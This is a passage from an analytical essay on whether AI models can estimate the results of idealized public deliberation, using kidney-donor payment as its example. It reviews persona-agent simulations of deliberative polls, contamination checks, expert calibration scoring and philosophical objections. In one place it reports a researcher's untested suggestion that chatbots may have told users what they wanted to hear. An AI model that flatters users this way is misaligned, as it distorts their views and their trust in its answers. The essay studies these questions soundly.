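Some of the error existed before any discussion. Jang and colleagues also compared 640 persona agents with national surveys on eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. The agents' answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 points on average, depending on the model. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol's agents got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Giving each agent a full life story worked no better than giving only sex, age, education and region.

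The agents also varied too little. On the original questionnaires, two GPT-6-sol agents with the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time for the environmental questions the researchers compared. The figure for two real people with the same characteristics was 4% to 8%.

The agents did better at ranking groups in the reactor poll. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The records included party support, which may have helped. But the models' estimates for individual groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

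To find out whether discussion caused the later changes, Jang and colleagues reran the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. The final resume shares differed from those in the debates by at most 9 points. On the environment and birth-rate questions, groups in five of the six models also reached nearly the same final positions whether or not the agents could see one another's contributions. So agents can change sides during a debate without the other agents' arguments being the cause.

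Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this. Two other language models scored GPT-6-sol's debates for how well speakers justified their views and how much respect they showed. Monologues scored at least as high as debates, and groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as groups in which almost half did. If a developer shows us a thoughtful simulated discussion about kidney payments, we can read its arguments, but the discussion isn't evidence that real people would respond to them in the same way.

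Agents also changed their minds far less when the prompt reminded them of their position. On the environment and birth-rate questions, 40% to 50% of agents switched sides over three rounds if the prompt didn't mention their starting side. When one line in the first round stated it, 0% to 27% switched, depending on the model and on how the researchers had assigned the sides. So a developer can make simulated citizens look open-minded or stubborn by adding or deleting a sentence, and it isn't obvious which version is more like real people.

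The same technique brought the reactor simulation closer to the real results when Jang and colleagues told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey. The final shares in favor of resuming were between 43% and 54%, and for two models the difference from the panel was no longer statistically significant. But most of the improvement came from agents taking whichever side the prompt gave them. Among agents whose own answer after reading the summaries differed from the side in the prompt, 88% to 100% switched to that side. The panel's overall share had barely changed since the first survey, so agents could match it closely by repeating the first survey's answers. The technique would probably have failed in the Australian poll, where opinion shifted by a net 16 points.

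Another experiment tested how agents respond to other participants. Each agent read an argument, labeled in one of four ways, against its current position. The table shows how many of GPT-6-sol's agents then switched sides.

| Label on the argument | Agents who switched |
|---|---|
| The agent's own previous contribution | 93% |
| No source | 75% |
| An expert who has studied the issue | 34% |
| Another participant in the group | 18% |

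All six models followed an argument less often when it came from another participant than when it had no source. Taking fellow citizens' arguments seriously is supposed to be a large part of deliberation, so this result is troubling for anyone who wants to simulate deliberation.

The simulation gave the models summaries of only about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had study materials, expert presentations and a three-day session with moderators. If the summary of the case for stopping was the more persuasive of the two, the summaries caused some of the error. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, and several of the six are their developers' smaller, cheaper models. A stronger model with a full briefing and reasoning switched on might do better.

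### Did the models already know the result?

A language model may have read about a past poll during training, which would make a match with the real result nearly worthless as evidence. Jang and colleagues asked six models directly, without a persona, what the Shin-Kori panel had recommended. All six correctly answered that it was resuming construction, yet simulations that used the same models ended with majorities for stopping it.

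They then repeated the simulation with the reactors renamed "Garam units 1 and 2" and several place names changed. If knowledge of the real poll had caused the mismatch, the models should have come closer to the panel in the fictional version. No model came more than 2 points closer, and three moved further away.

| | Final resume share, real name | Final resume share, fictional name |
|---|---|---|
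| Real panel | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 44.2% | 37.3% |
| GPT-6-luna | 45.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.1% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 30.6% | 30.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 36.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 43.0% | 43.2% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that knowing the outcome doesn't explain the failure. That seems right, but three models' estimates moved away from the panel's result without the real names. The names had raised those estimates, by 26 points for GPT-6-luna, perhaps because the models remembered the outcome or because they had ordinary associations with the plant and the region. Either way, the version with the real names probably made those models look more accurate than they are.

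A model could also have recognised the case despite the changed names, because the fictional version still mentioned the Fukushima disaster, the earthquake in Gyeongju and the original construction costs. For kidney payments, the equivalent precaution would be to test the AI on a deliberative poll with unpublished results.

### Hostility between parties in America in One Room

America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters for several days of discussion in 2019. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave persona agents the profiles of those voters, each listing 13 characteristics. The agents answered survey questions before and after reading balanced information on immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy.

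Five of the questions measured hostility towards supporters of the other party, for instance by asking whether "those people" were thinking clearly. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, and how far each model's change was from the change among people.

| | Change in hostility | Distance from the human change |
|---|---|---|
| People | -0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -1.36 | 1.15 |
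| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -1.04 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -1.42 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.1's agents became more hostile as people became less so. Gemini's, Claude's and Llama's agents became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did. DeepSeek's agents hardly changed, and because people changed little too, its figure was the closest to the human one. Wali and Tayyab still count this as a failure, and they are right that a model whose agents never respond to information isn't simulating deliberation. As in South Korea, predicting no change would have been more accurate than any of the models.

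Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models fall back on stereotypes of the people they are playing, such as the angry partisan, instead of reasoning from the information, which they call *self-sycophancy*. When they named the parties explicitly and left out independents, GPT-5.1's agents became more hostile towards the other party (+0.24) but much less negative about their own (-1.09). Gemini's agents changed in the opposite directions (-0.34 and +0.42), so the two models seem to have different stereotypes. The researchers acknowledge that behaviour alone can't establish what goes on inside the models.

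In a control experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political information with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points among both GPT-5.1's agents and Gemini's. They infer that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility. Unrelated articles can also apparently move simulated voters more than three times as far as several days of discussion moved real ones, so some of the change in the main experiment may come from putting any long text before the question. Subtracting the control result would leave a fall of about 0.61 points for Gemini, which is still too large, and a rise of about 1.25 points for GPT-5.1, which is even further from the human result.

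Wali and Tayyab measured changes because a wrong starting point doesn't affect a change. But an estimate such as 70% support for kidney payments is a level, and the starting points were often badly wrong. On one of the hostility questions, GPT-5.1's agents began at 4.47 and people at 7.67. Even if the agents had then shifted exactly as much as people did, their final level would have been off by about 3 points on a 10-point scale.

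None of the remedies they tried fixed both the direction and the size of the changes. Letting agents see one another's responses reduced GPT-5.1's increase in hostility from 0.50 to 0.17, but raised Gemini's overstatement from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. The researchers suggest holding a small deliberative poll on the topic and using the results to scale down the changes predicted by a model that overstates them. This could help with a series of polls on one subject, but it is less promising for a new topic because the same model can overstate the change on one question and get the direction wrong on another.

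Wali and Tayyab's main comparison was not quite fair, because the agents only read the information, whereas the voters also talked in small groups and listened to competing experts. If meeting opponents in person is what reduces hostility, we should not expect an agent that only reads to reproduce the effect. But that would not explain why three models overshot it. The five models are also older than the best ones now available, and Wali and Tayyab tested three of them with only 100 agents and 20 questions.

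### When real people talk to an AI

People could deliberate with an AI instead of with other participants. This would avoid the wrong starting opinions, since real people bring their own. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models about a policy topic or, as a control, about travel. They compared how views changed on 65 proposals with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls of 393 to 962 Americans each. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots.

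Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people discussed the topic with an AI. The association was statistically significant for the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). There was no evidence of it among people who had talked about travel. The similarity to the polls is notable because the policy conversations averaged only about ten minutes, much shorter than a deliberative poll.

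One difference is that the deliberative polls on American policy narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average views by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the AI conversations didn't narrow it (the change was +0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. Such a difference might not invalidate a forecast of overall support, but it would invalidate a forecast of how far ideal deliberators would come to agree.

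DeliberationBench tests whether AI influences people in a desirable way, so it doesn't show whether an AI can forecast a poll. A developer could still adapt the design to check forecasts cheaply by having a random sample discuss kidney payments with an AI and then answer a survey. But the AI could push participants towards its own view. If the same model also supplied the estimate, that influence would partly explain any match between the estimate and the survey results. The comparison would therefore need a different model for the conversations, and preferably a deliberative poll without AI as well.

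Hewitt and colleagues also had to leave out many questions because the polls were too old. On immigration, for example, the relevant facts had changed since 2019. A correct estimate of what people would conclude today could therefore differ from an old poll's results, so testers should ask the AI what people would have concluded in the year of the poll.

### A smaller role for simulation

Some supporters of simulated deliberation would use it to help real discussions rather than to predict anything, for instance by letting trainee moderators practise on simulated groups or by collecting arguments before a meeting. Jang and colleagues reach a similar view. Over three rounds, GPT-6-sol's agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons on both sides.

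For the kidney question, an AI could list the considerations it expects to change people's minds, and organisers could include them in a real panel's briefing. People can judge whether an argument is new and relevant by reading it, without knowing what share of ideal deliberators would accept it. They would still have to look for arguments the AI had left out. Jang and colleagues note that their benchmarks measured opinions rather than the range of arguments.

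### Asking for the result directly

The simulations tested whether a model can play hundreds of participants. The same model could be better at directly forecasting what share of a panel will favour a policy, because it can start from current opinion polls and allow for the fact that overall support often moves only a little. A simulation is accurate only if every agent's starting opinion and reaction to each argument are about right, or if the errors cancel. The poor results in South Korea and America are therefore strong evidence against estimates from persona agents, but weaker evidence against direct forecasts.

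Direct forecasts are also much more vulnerable to contamination from outcomes in the model's training data. If Jang and colleagues had used their question about the panel's recommendation as a forecasting test, all six models would have passed by recalling the answer. A fair test needs polls held after the model's training data ends, or polls whose results are still secret. Testers should record the forecasts before the event so nobody can choose the best of several attempts afterwards.

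The forecasts also need something simple to beat. One useful measure compares the AI's errors with those of a forecaster who always predicts that deliberation will change nothing:

skill = 1 − (AI's average squared error ÷ average squared change in the polls)

A perfect AI scores 1, and an AI that is no better than assuming no change scores 0. If an AI missed the final results in both South Korea and Australia by 6 points, its average squared error would be 36. Opinion changed by 2.2 points in South Korea and 16 in Australia, so the average squared change is about 130, and the AI's skill would be 0.72. On the South Korean poll alone, the same 6-point error would give a skill of about -6. A tester who used only polls in which opinion barely moved could easily reject a good forecaster, or accept one that only repeats the latest survey.

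Because of sampling error, even the best forecaster should also expect some error. For a panel of 500 that divides evenly, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which adds about 5 to the average squared error. If an AI's average squared error over many such polls is 25, roughly 20 of that comes from the AI, so its typical error is about 4.5 points instead of 5. The correction would be larger if members of the same discussion group influenced one another.

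Building such a record would take a long time. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford alone has conducted more than 150 deliberative polls since 1994, or about five a year. Each poll usually covers many proposals, but proposals that share a panel and a booklet can share the same errors, and the 65 in DeliberationBench came from only four panels. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so an AI would probably be several generations out of date by the time it had forecast thirty new polls.

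## Does a match with real deliberation carry over to the idealized case?

Suppose an AI has forecast thirty deliberative polls before they took place and was within 3 points of most results. It also estimates that 70% of adults would favour paying kidney donors after ideal deliberation. Since its forecasts of real deliberations were accurate, it's natural to infer that its estimate for one that people can't hold is probably accurate too.

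The inference assumes that whatever makes the estimator succeed with real deliberation also works in the idealized case. Three AIs could have the same record on deliberative polls for different reasons. One might predict how people react to new facts, another might have learned that overall support usually moves by only a few points, and a third might know which kinds of speaker win over an audience in a weekend. Skill at predicting reactions to facts should still help when deliberators have unlimited time. The rule that support moves little might fail completely, and a speaker's charm isn't supposed to influence ideal deliberators.

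Suppose the AI's record makes it 95% likely to be accurate about ideal deliberation if the premise is true, but only 20% likely if it is false. Someone who gives the premise a 40% chance should then have this much confidence in the estimate:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50%

Further successful polls could raise the 95% to nearly 100%, which would add only 2 points. Evidence that raised the premise's chance from 40% to 60% would add 15 points. So once an AI has a good record, testing the premise is much more useful than running another poll.

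### How a poll differs from the ideal

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, call the views a person would hold after unlimited information and unlimited reflection her "full-consideration" attitudes. They say that nobody ever knows these attitudes and that their theory only needs to assume such attitudes exist. They treat deliberation as a matter of degree. At the top is something like the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which people make and answer every argument and weigh them all without coercion. Most everyday conversation is near the bottom, and a deliberative poll is somewhere in between.

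| | Deliberative poll | Ideal deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A weekend, after some weeks of notice | Unlimited |
| Information | A balanced booklet and panels of experts | Every relevant fact, perhaps including facts nobody has discovered |
| Group | A small group, assigned at random | Depends on the definition, and could be everyone |
| Power among speakers | Moderators restrain the talkative, but some people are still more confident and articulate | Only the arguments count |

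If changing one of these features within a poll makes little difference, the gap between the poll and the ideal may matter less for that feature. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues ran such an experiment near New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. According to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the randomized-trials research centre J-PAL, 133 people discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new commercial developments. The researchers randomly chose which topic each group discussed first, and everyone answered a questionnaire between the two sessions.

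At that point, people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it a lot. The others had received the same invitation and booklet, but their views hadn't changed. The discussion and the questions to experts therefore caused most of the shift. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people already knew the arguments. In the previous year, the region's most popular daily newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

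This partly supports the premise, because people seem to change their minds more when they meet unfamiliar arguments than familiar ones. Being able to tell which arguments are new to people would also help an AI estimate what ideal deliberation would conclude. Most people have probably heard few arguments about kidney payments, so the AI should expect their opinions to change a lot. But the experiment can't show what years of reflection would do, because each session lasted only hours and the sample of 133 was small.

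Farrar and another group of colleagues studied whether the other members of a discussion group influence a person's opinions. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences in the United States* describes three experiments from 2004 and 2005, in which the researchers randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 groups. The opinions of a person's group affected her own on only 4 of 34 questions. Chance alone would produce one or two such results if the researchers used the usual 5% threshold. In the later experiments, they also varied the size of the groups, whether members saw one another's answers, and how actively the moderator intervened. None of these changes affected people's opinions.

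These results suggest that an AI can ignore many details of who sits with whom. But the participants were much more likely than the average American to have a college degree, and random assignment rarely produces a group whose members all agree. The researchers also didn't test an ideal deliberation among millions of people, or one among equally articulate people.

### Do groups push people to extremes?

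The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion itself can distort opinion. A group that leans one way before a discussion tends to lean further the same way afterwards, which is called *group polarization*. Experiments with mock juries have repeatedly found this effect. Sunstein (2000) gives two causes in *Deliberative Trouble?*. People want to hold a certain position relative to the rest of their group, so they adjust their views when they learn what others think. They also hear a limited pool of arguments, most of which favour the side the group already prefers.

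If polarization were common in deliberative polls, an AI could match the polls by predicting conformity. Its good record would then be evidence that it can predict conformity, which most definitions of ideal deliberation are meant to exclude.

Sunstein himself distinguished the polls from the polarization experiments. Poll participants don't vote as a group, a moderator oversees the discussion, the groups are diverse, and the booklets give detailed arguments for both sides. Fishkin and Luskin similarly argue in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005) that participants have less reason to conform, because they have no verdict to reach and record their final views in a confidential questionnaire. In the polls that Fishkin and Luskin had analysed, about half of the small groups polarized.

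Luskin and Sood's team later tested this on 372 small groups from 21 polls. They treated each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gave 2,601 cases. They placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three patterns that social pressure would be expected to produce.

| Pattern | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Members' views become more alike | 59.5% | 0.013 |
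| The group moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | -0.022 |
| The group moves towards the initial views of its male, better-educated or richer members | 44.7% to 48.5% | -0.015 to 0.008 |

A negative size means the groups moved the other way on average. All of these effects are tiny compared with the average person's change of opinion, which was 0.203 on the same scale. This is strong evidence that deliberative polls don't routinely polarize people, although one of the researchers, Fishkin, invented them.

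Luskin and colleagues go further, arguing that people who aren't yielding to social pressure are probably weighing the merits, and that weighing the merits moves them towards their full-consideration attitudes. The data fit that explanation, but also others. Suppose the booklet on kidney payments described the benefits more vividly than the risks, and this made every group more favourable. Groups that began in favour would move towards the nearer extreme, and groups that began against would move towards the middle. About half the groups would polarize, as in the table, while all of them moved away from what ideal deliberators would conclude.

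Sunstein also considers ideal conditions in which every deliberator has full information. The pool of arguments would then no longer be limited, so one of his two causes of polarization would disappear. He calls full information an extremely stringent requirement and adds that it would leave much less for deliberation to do. The other cause, conformity, could remain. In a discussion among all the citizens of a country, he suggests, people would hear nearly every argument but might still shift their views to fit in. Whether ideal deliberators polarize therefore depends partly on whether the definition of ideal deliberation lets them care what others think of them.

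### Scoring estimators on questions with known answers

Engineers and health agencies often need figures they can't get from data, so they ask experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* to decide which experts to trust (Colson and Cooke 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). Analysts add *calibration questions* to the questions they care about. These are questions from the same field whose answers the analysts will know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

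Each expert then receives two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is, roughly, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If 7 of 10 true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000. *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are. Analysts ignore experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, and weight the rest in the combined estimate by the product of their two scores.

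A tester could do the same with AIs, asking each for ranges on deliberative polls with unpublished results, then using the resulting weights to combine their figures for kidney payments. The scores would probably rule out some of the AIs. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015.

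Colson and Cooke checked whether the weights help on new questions by calculating them from 80% of each study's calibration questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted combination outperformed a plain average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted combination outperformed the plain average in 42.

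Most of the advantage of weighting came from narrower ranges. The average score for statistical accuracy was 0.43 with weights and 0.54 without, while a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. So weighting made the estimates more precise and slightly less accurate. The benefit depended heavily on having at least one good expert. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the combined score was about 2.1 times that of the plain average, and 1.2 times when it was below. If every AI is poor at forecasting polls, weighting them will help little.

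Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, and the real experts differed far more in performance than the shuffled ones. So skill on one question carries over to other questions in the same field, and the inference to ideal deliberation depends partly on this.

However, these tests only show that skill on some questions with known answers carries over to other questions with known answers. Analysts can rarely observe the quantities they care about, which, as Colson and Cooke point out, is why they need experts. They therefore have to assume that the real questions are similar to the calibration questions. That assumption is modest when both concern bacteria in food, but much larger when the calibration questions concern weekends of discussion and the real one concerns unlimited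 time.

The choice of questions therefore matters a lot. Questions about donors' health, for example, would mostly test medical knowledge. A better set would include both moral and factual questions, polls in which opinion shifted substantially, and the longest deliberations held so far.

### Extrapolating from longer deliberations

Another way to support the inference is to hold deliberations of increasing length and see where the results are heading. Suppose that 50% of a panel favours kidney payments at the start, 58% after one weekend, 62% after two and 64% after three. The increases are 8, 4 and 2 points, each half the one before. If the pattern continues, the remaining increases will add up to 2 points:

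share after n weekends = 66 − 16 × (½)ⁿ

The limit is 66%, so an AI's estimate of 70% would be 4 points too high. Some evidence suggests that such a curve would flatten. In New Haven, views moved less on the familiar airport issue. Opinion also barely changed in a Danish deliberative poll on adopting the euro, and Fishkin and Luskin attribute this to the Danes having already held six referendums on European matters.

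But the same four figures also fit a very different future. Perhaps deliberators learn the facts in the first few weekends and only much later change their minds about whether payment exploits the poor. Suppose this slower change eventually lowers support by 30 points, and half of that drop has happened by the twelfth weekend.

| Weekends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
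| Opinion levels off | 50% | 58% | 62% | 64% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Opinion reverses late | 50% | 58% | 62% | 64% | 66% | 51% | 36% |

If the slow change follows a standard S-shaped curve, it lowers the figure for the third weekend by less than a hundredth of a point. No survey could detect that, so nobody could tell after three weekends whether the limit was 66% or 36%.

Sampling error is also a serious problem. If the last figure had been 65% instead of 64%, the final two increases would have been 4 and 3 points, and continuing that pattern would give a limit of 74%. If it had been 63%, the limit would be about 63%. To measure the final 2-point increase to within 1 point using separate panels, organisers would need about 18,000 people in each. Following one panel would take fewer people, but the whole curve would then depend on that panel's booklet and speakers.

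Extrapolation works best if deliberation keeps pushing opinion in the same direction. Luskin and colleagues give a reason to expect this, though they have no way to test it. They think a lifetime of inattention and one-sided news pulls people away from the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, and that a few days of discussion are more likely to undo part of that effect than to overshoot.

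The Danish poll shows that the direction of change can reverse during deliberation. The organisers also surveyed participants when they arrived for the weekend. In the weeks at home, supporters and opponents of the euro had each mostly learned facts that suited their own side. During the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had been avoiding. Votes hardly changed, but someone extrapolating from the weeks at home would have wrongly predicted that more deliberation would make people's knowledge more one-sided.

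Longer deliberations are still worth holding. A citizens' assembly that meets for a year would show whether opinion reverses in that time. If opinion did reverse, an AI that had predicted it would deserve more trust than one that had assumed the earlier trend would continue.

### Predicting the moral views of a later age

Historical records cover much longer periods. Researchers can train a model only on text written before a certain date, ask it to predict later opinion on a moral question, and compare its prediction with what people came to think. Opinions can change a great deal over a century, so a model that always predicts no change would do badly.

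*ProgressGym* (2024) is a set of tests built on this idea. It uses text from nine centuries and 18 historical language models, each tied to one century. In one test, an AI has to anticipate how values will change next. The models represent the people of each century, so an AI's score depends partly on how well a model captures, say, fourteenth-century morals from surviving writings. The models are also versions of Meta's Llama 3 with further training on old text. Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern writing, so a correct "prediction" of later views could come from memory.

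Newer models avoid that problem. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced Ranke-4B, a family of small models trained from scratch on text ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. A tester could ask the 1913 model what people would think of colonial rule fifty years later, with little risk that its training text contained the answer.

However, a model can predict later opinion accurately and still be wrong about what idealized deliberation would conclude. Views change because of wars, migration, new technology, propaganda and the deaths of older generations, as well as better arguments. In 1984 the United States banned the sale of human organs, a year after a Virginia doctor proposed a business to broker kidneys. A model trained on text up to 1983 that predicted the ban would have been right about American politics. But legislators deliberating under ideal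 conditions might have either reached the same conclusion or chosen a regulated system of payment.

If testers count only the changes they consider moral progress, such as the end of legal slavery, today's views become the answer key. An AI could then score well by predicting that people would gradually come to agree with us, and the test couldn't show whether ideal deliberation would also overturn some of our current views.

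Historical tests are better suited to the factual parts of an estimate than to the parts about values. If people changed their minds about a medical practice after doctors showed that it was harmful, better information was probably the cause, and ideal deliberators would have that information too. An AI that predicts many such changes is probably good at judging how people respond to evidence, but these tests don't show whether it can predict how reflection would change people's values.

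### When the ideal changes the deliberators

All these methods assume that ideal deliberators are people like poll participants, but with more time and information. Some philosophers doubt this in their criticism of the *full-information account*, which holds that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant.

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person may be unable to have all the knowledge such an account requires. To compare two lives properly, she needs to know what each is like from the inside, but living one can make it impossible to experience the other as someone who had known nothing else would. In the kidney case, a deliberator would need to know how it feels to be desperate enough to sell a kidney and how the offer looks to someone who has never worried about money. If she lives through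 both in turn, her memory of the first will affect how she experiences the second, but if she forgets the first, she can't compare them.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a person might need a different character and different abilities to become fully informed. The informed version might no longer be the same person in any sense she cares about, and she could reasonably ask why that version's wishes should count as hers. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) considers versions of a person who are vastly more intelligent or have reflected for an extremely long time. He argues that there are many ways to idealize someone, that they may lead to different conclusions, and that there may be no fact about which way is correct.

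If these objections are right, a poll differs from the ideal in kind as well as in degree. A weekend of discussion changes what participants know and think, but they are still recognisably the same people. An AI could be excellent at predicting how such people respond to arguments but unable to predict what a being with very different abilities would conclude. Rawls's original position is even further from a poll, because the parties in it do not know who they are, and no amount of discussion would make poll participants forget that about themselves.

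Small changes in an imagined procedure can greatly alter its outcome, so Fishkin and Luskin would rather rely on a real experiment in which participants actually deliberate. That avoids arbitrary choices about imaginary minds. But organisers still have to choose the booklet, the experts and the length of the event, and they learn only what people conclude under those conditions.

The best reply in defense of full information is that a person could become fully informed gradually. She could start with a small step that she already regards as an improvement, such as reading the studies of donors' health or spending a day with people who sold a kidney, and her slightly better-informed self would then choose the next step. Because each version of her endorses the one that follows, it is much more plausible that the final conclusion is hers than if she had changed all at once. The early steps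 also resemble what happens in a deliberative poll, so an AI's record on polls is good evidence of how well it can estimate their results.

The reply is weaker when there are many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of changing her in a way her original self would have rejected, a hundred steps have a 63% chance of including at least one such change. The person at the end might approve of every change, including the harmful ones, because the changes shaped her judgment.

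It would therefore be safer to ask the AI a more modest question, such as what adults would conclude after a year of well-run discussion using the best evidence available today. This is close enough to real deliberation that a good record on polls would be strong evidence for the AI's estimate, and a long citizens' assembly could test it directly. But the estimate would not tell us what people would want after centuries of reflection, or if they were wiser than anyone alive, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky hoped to find out.
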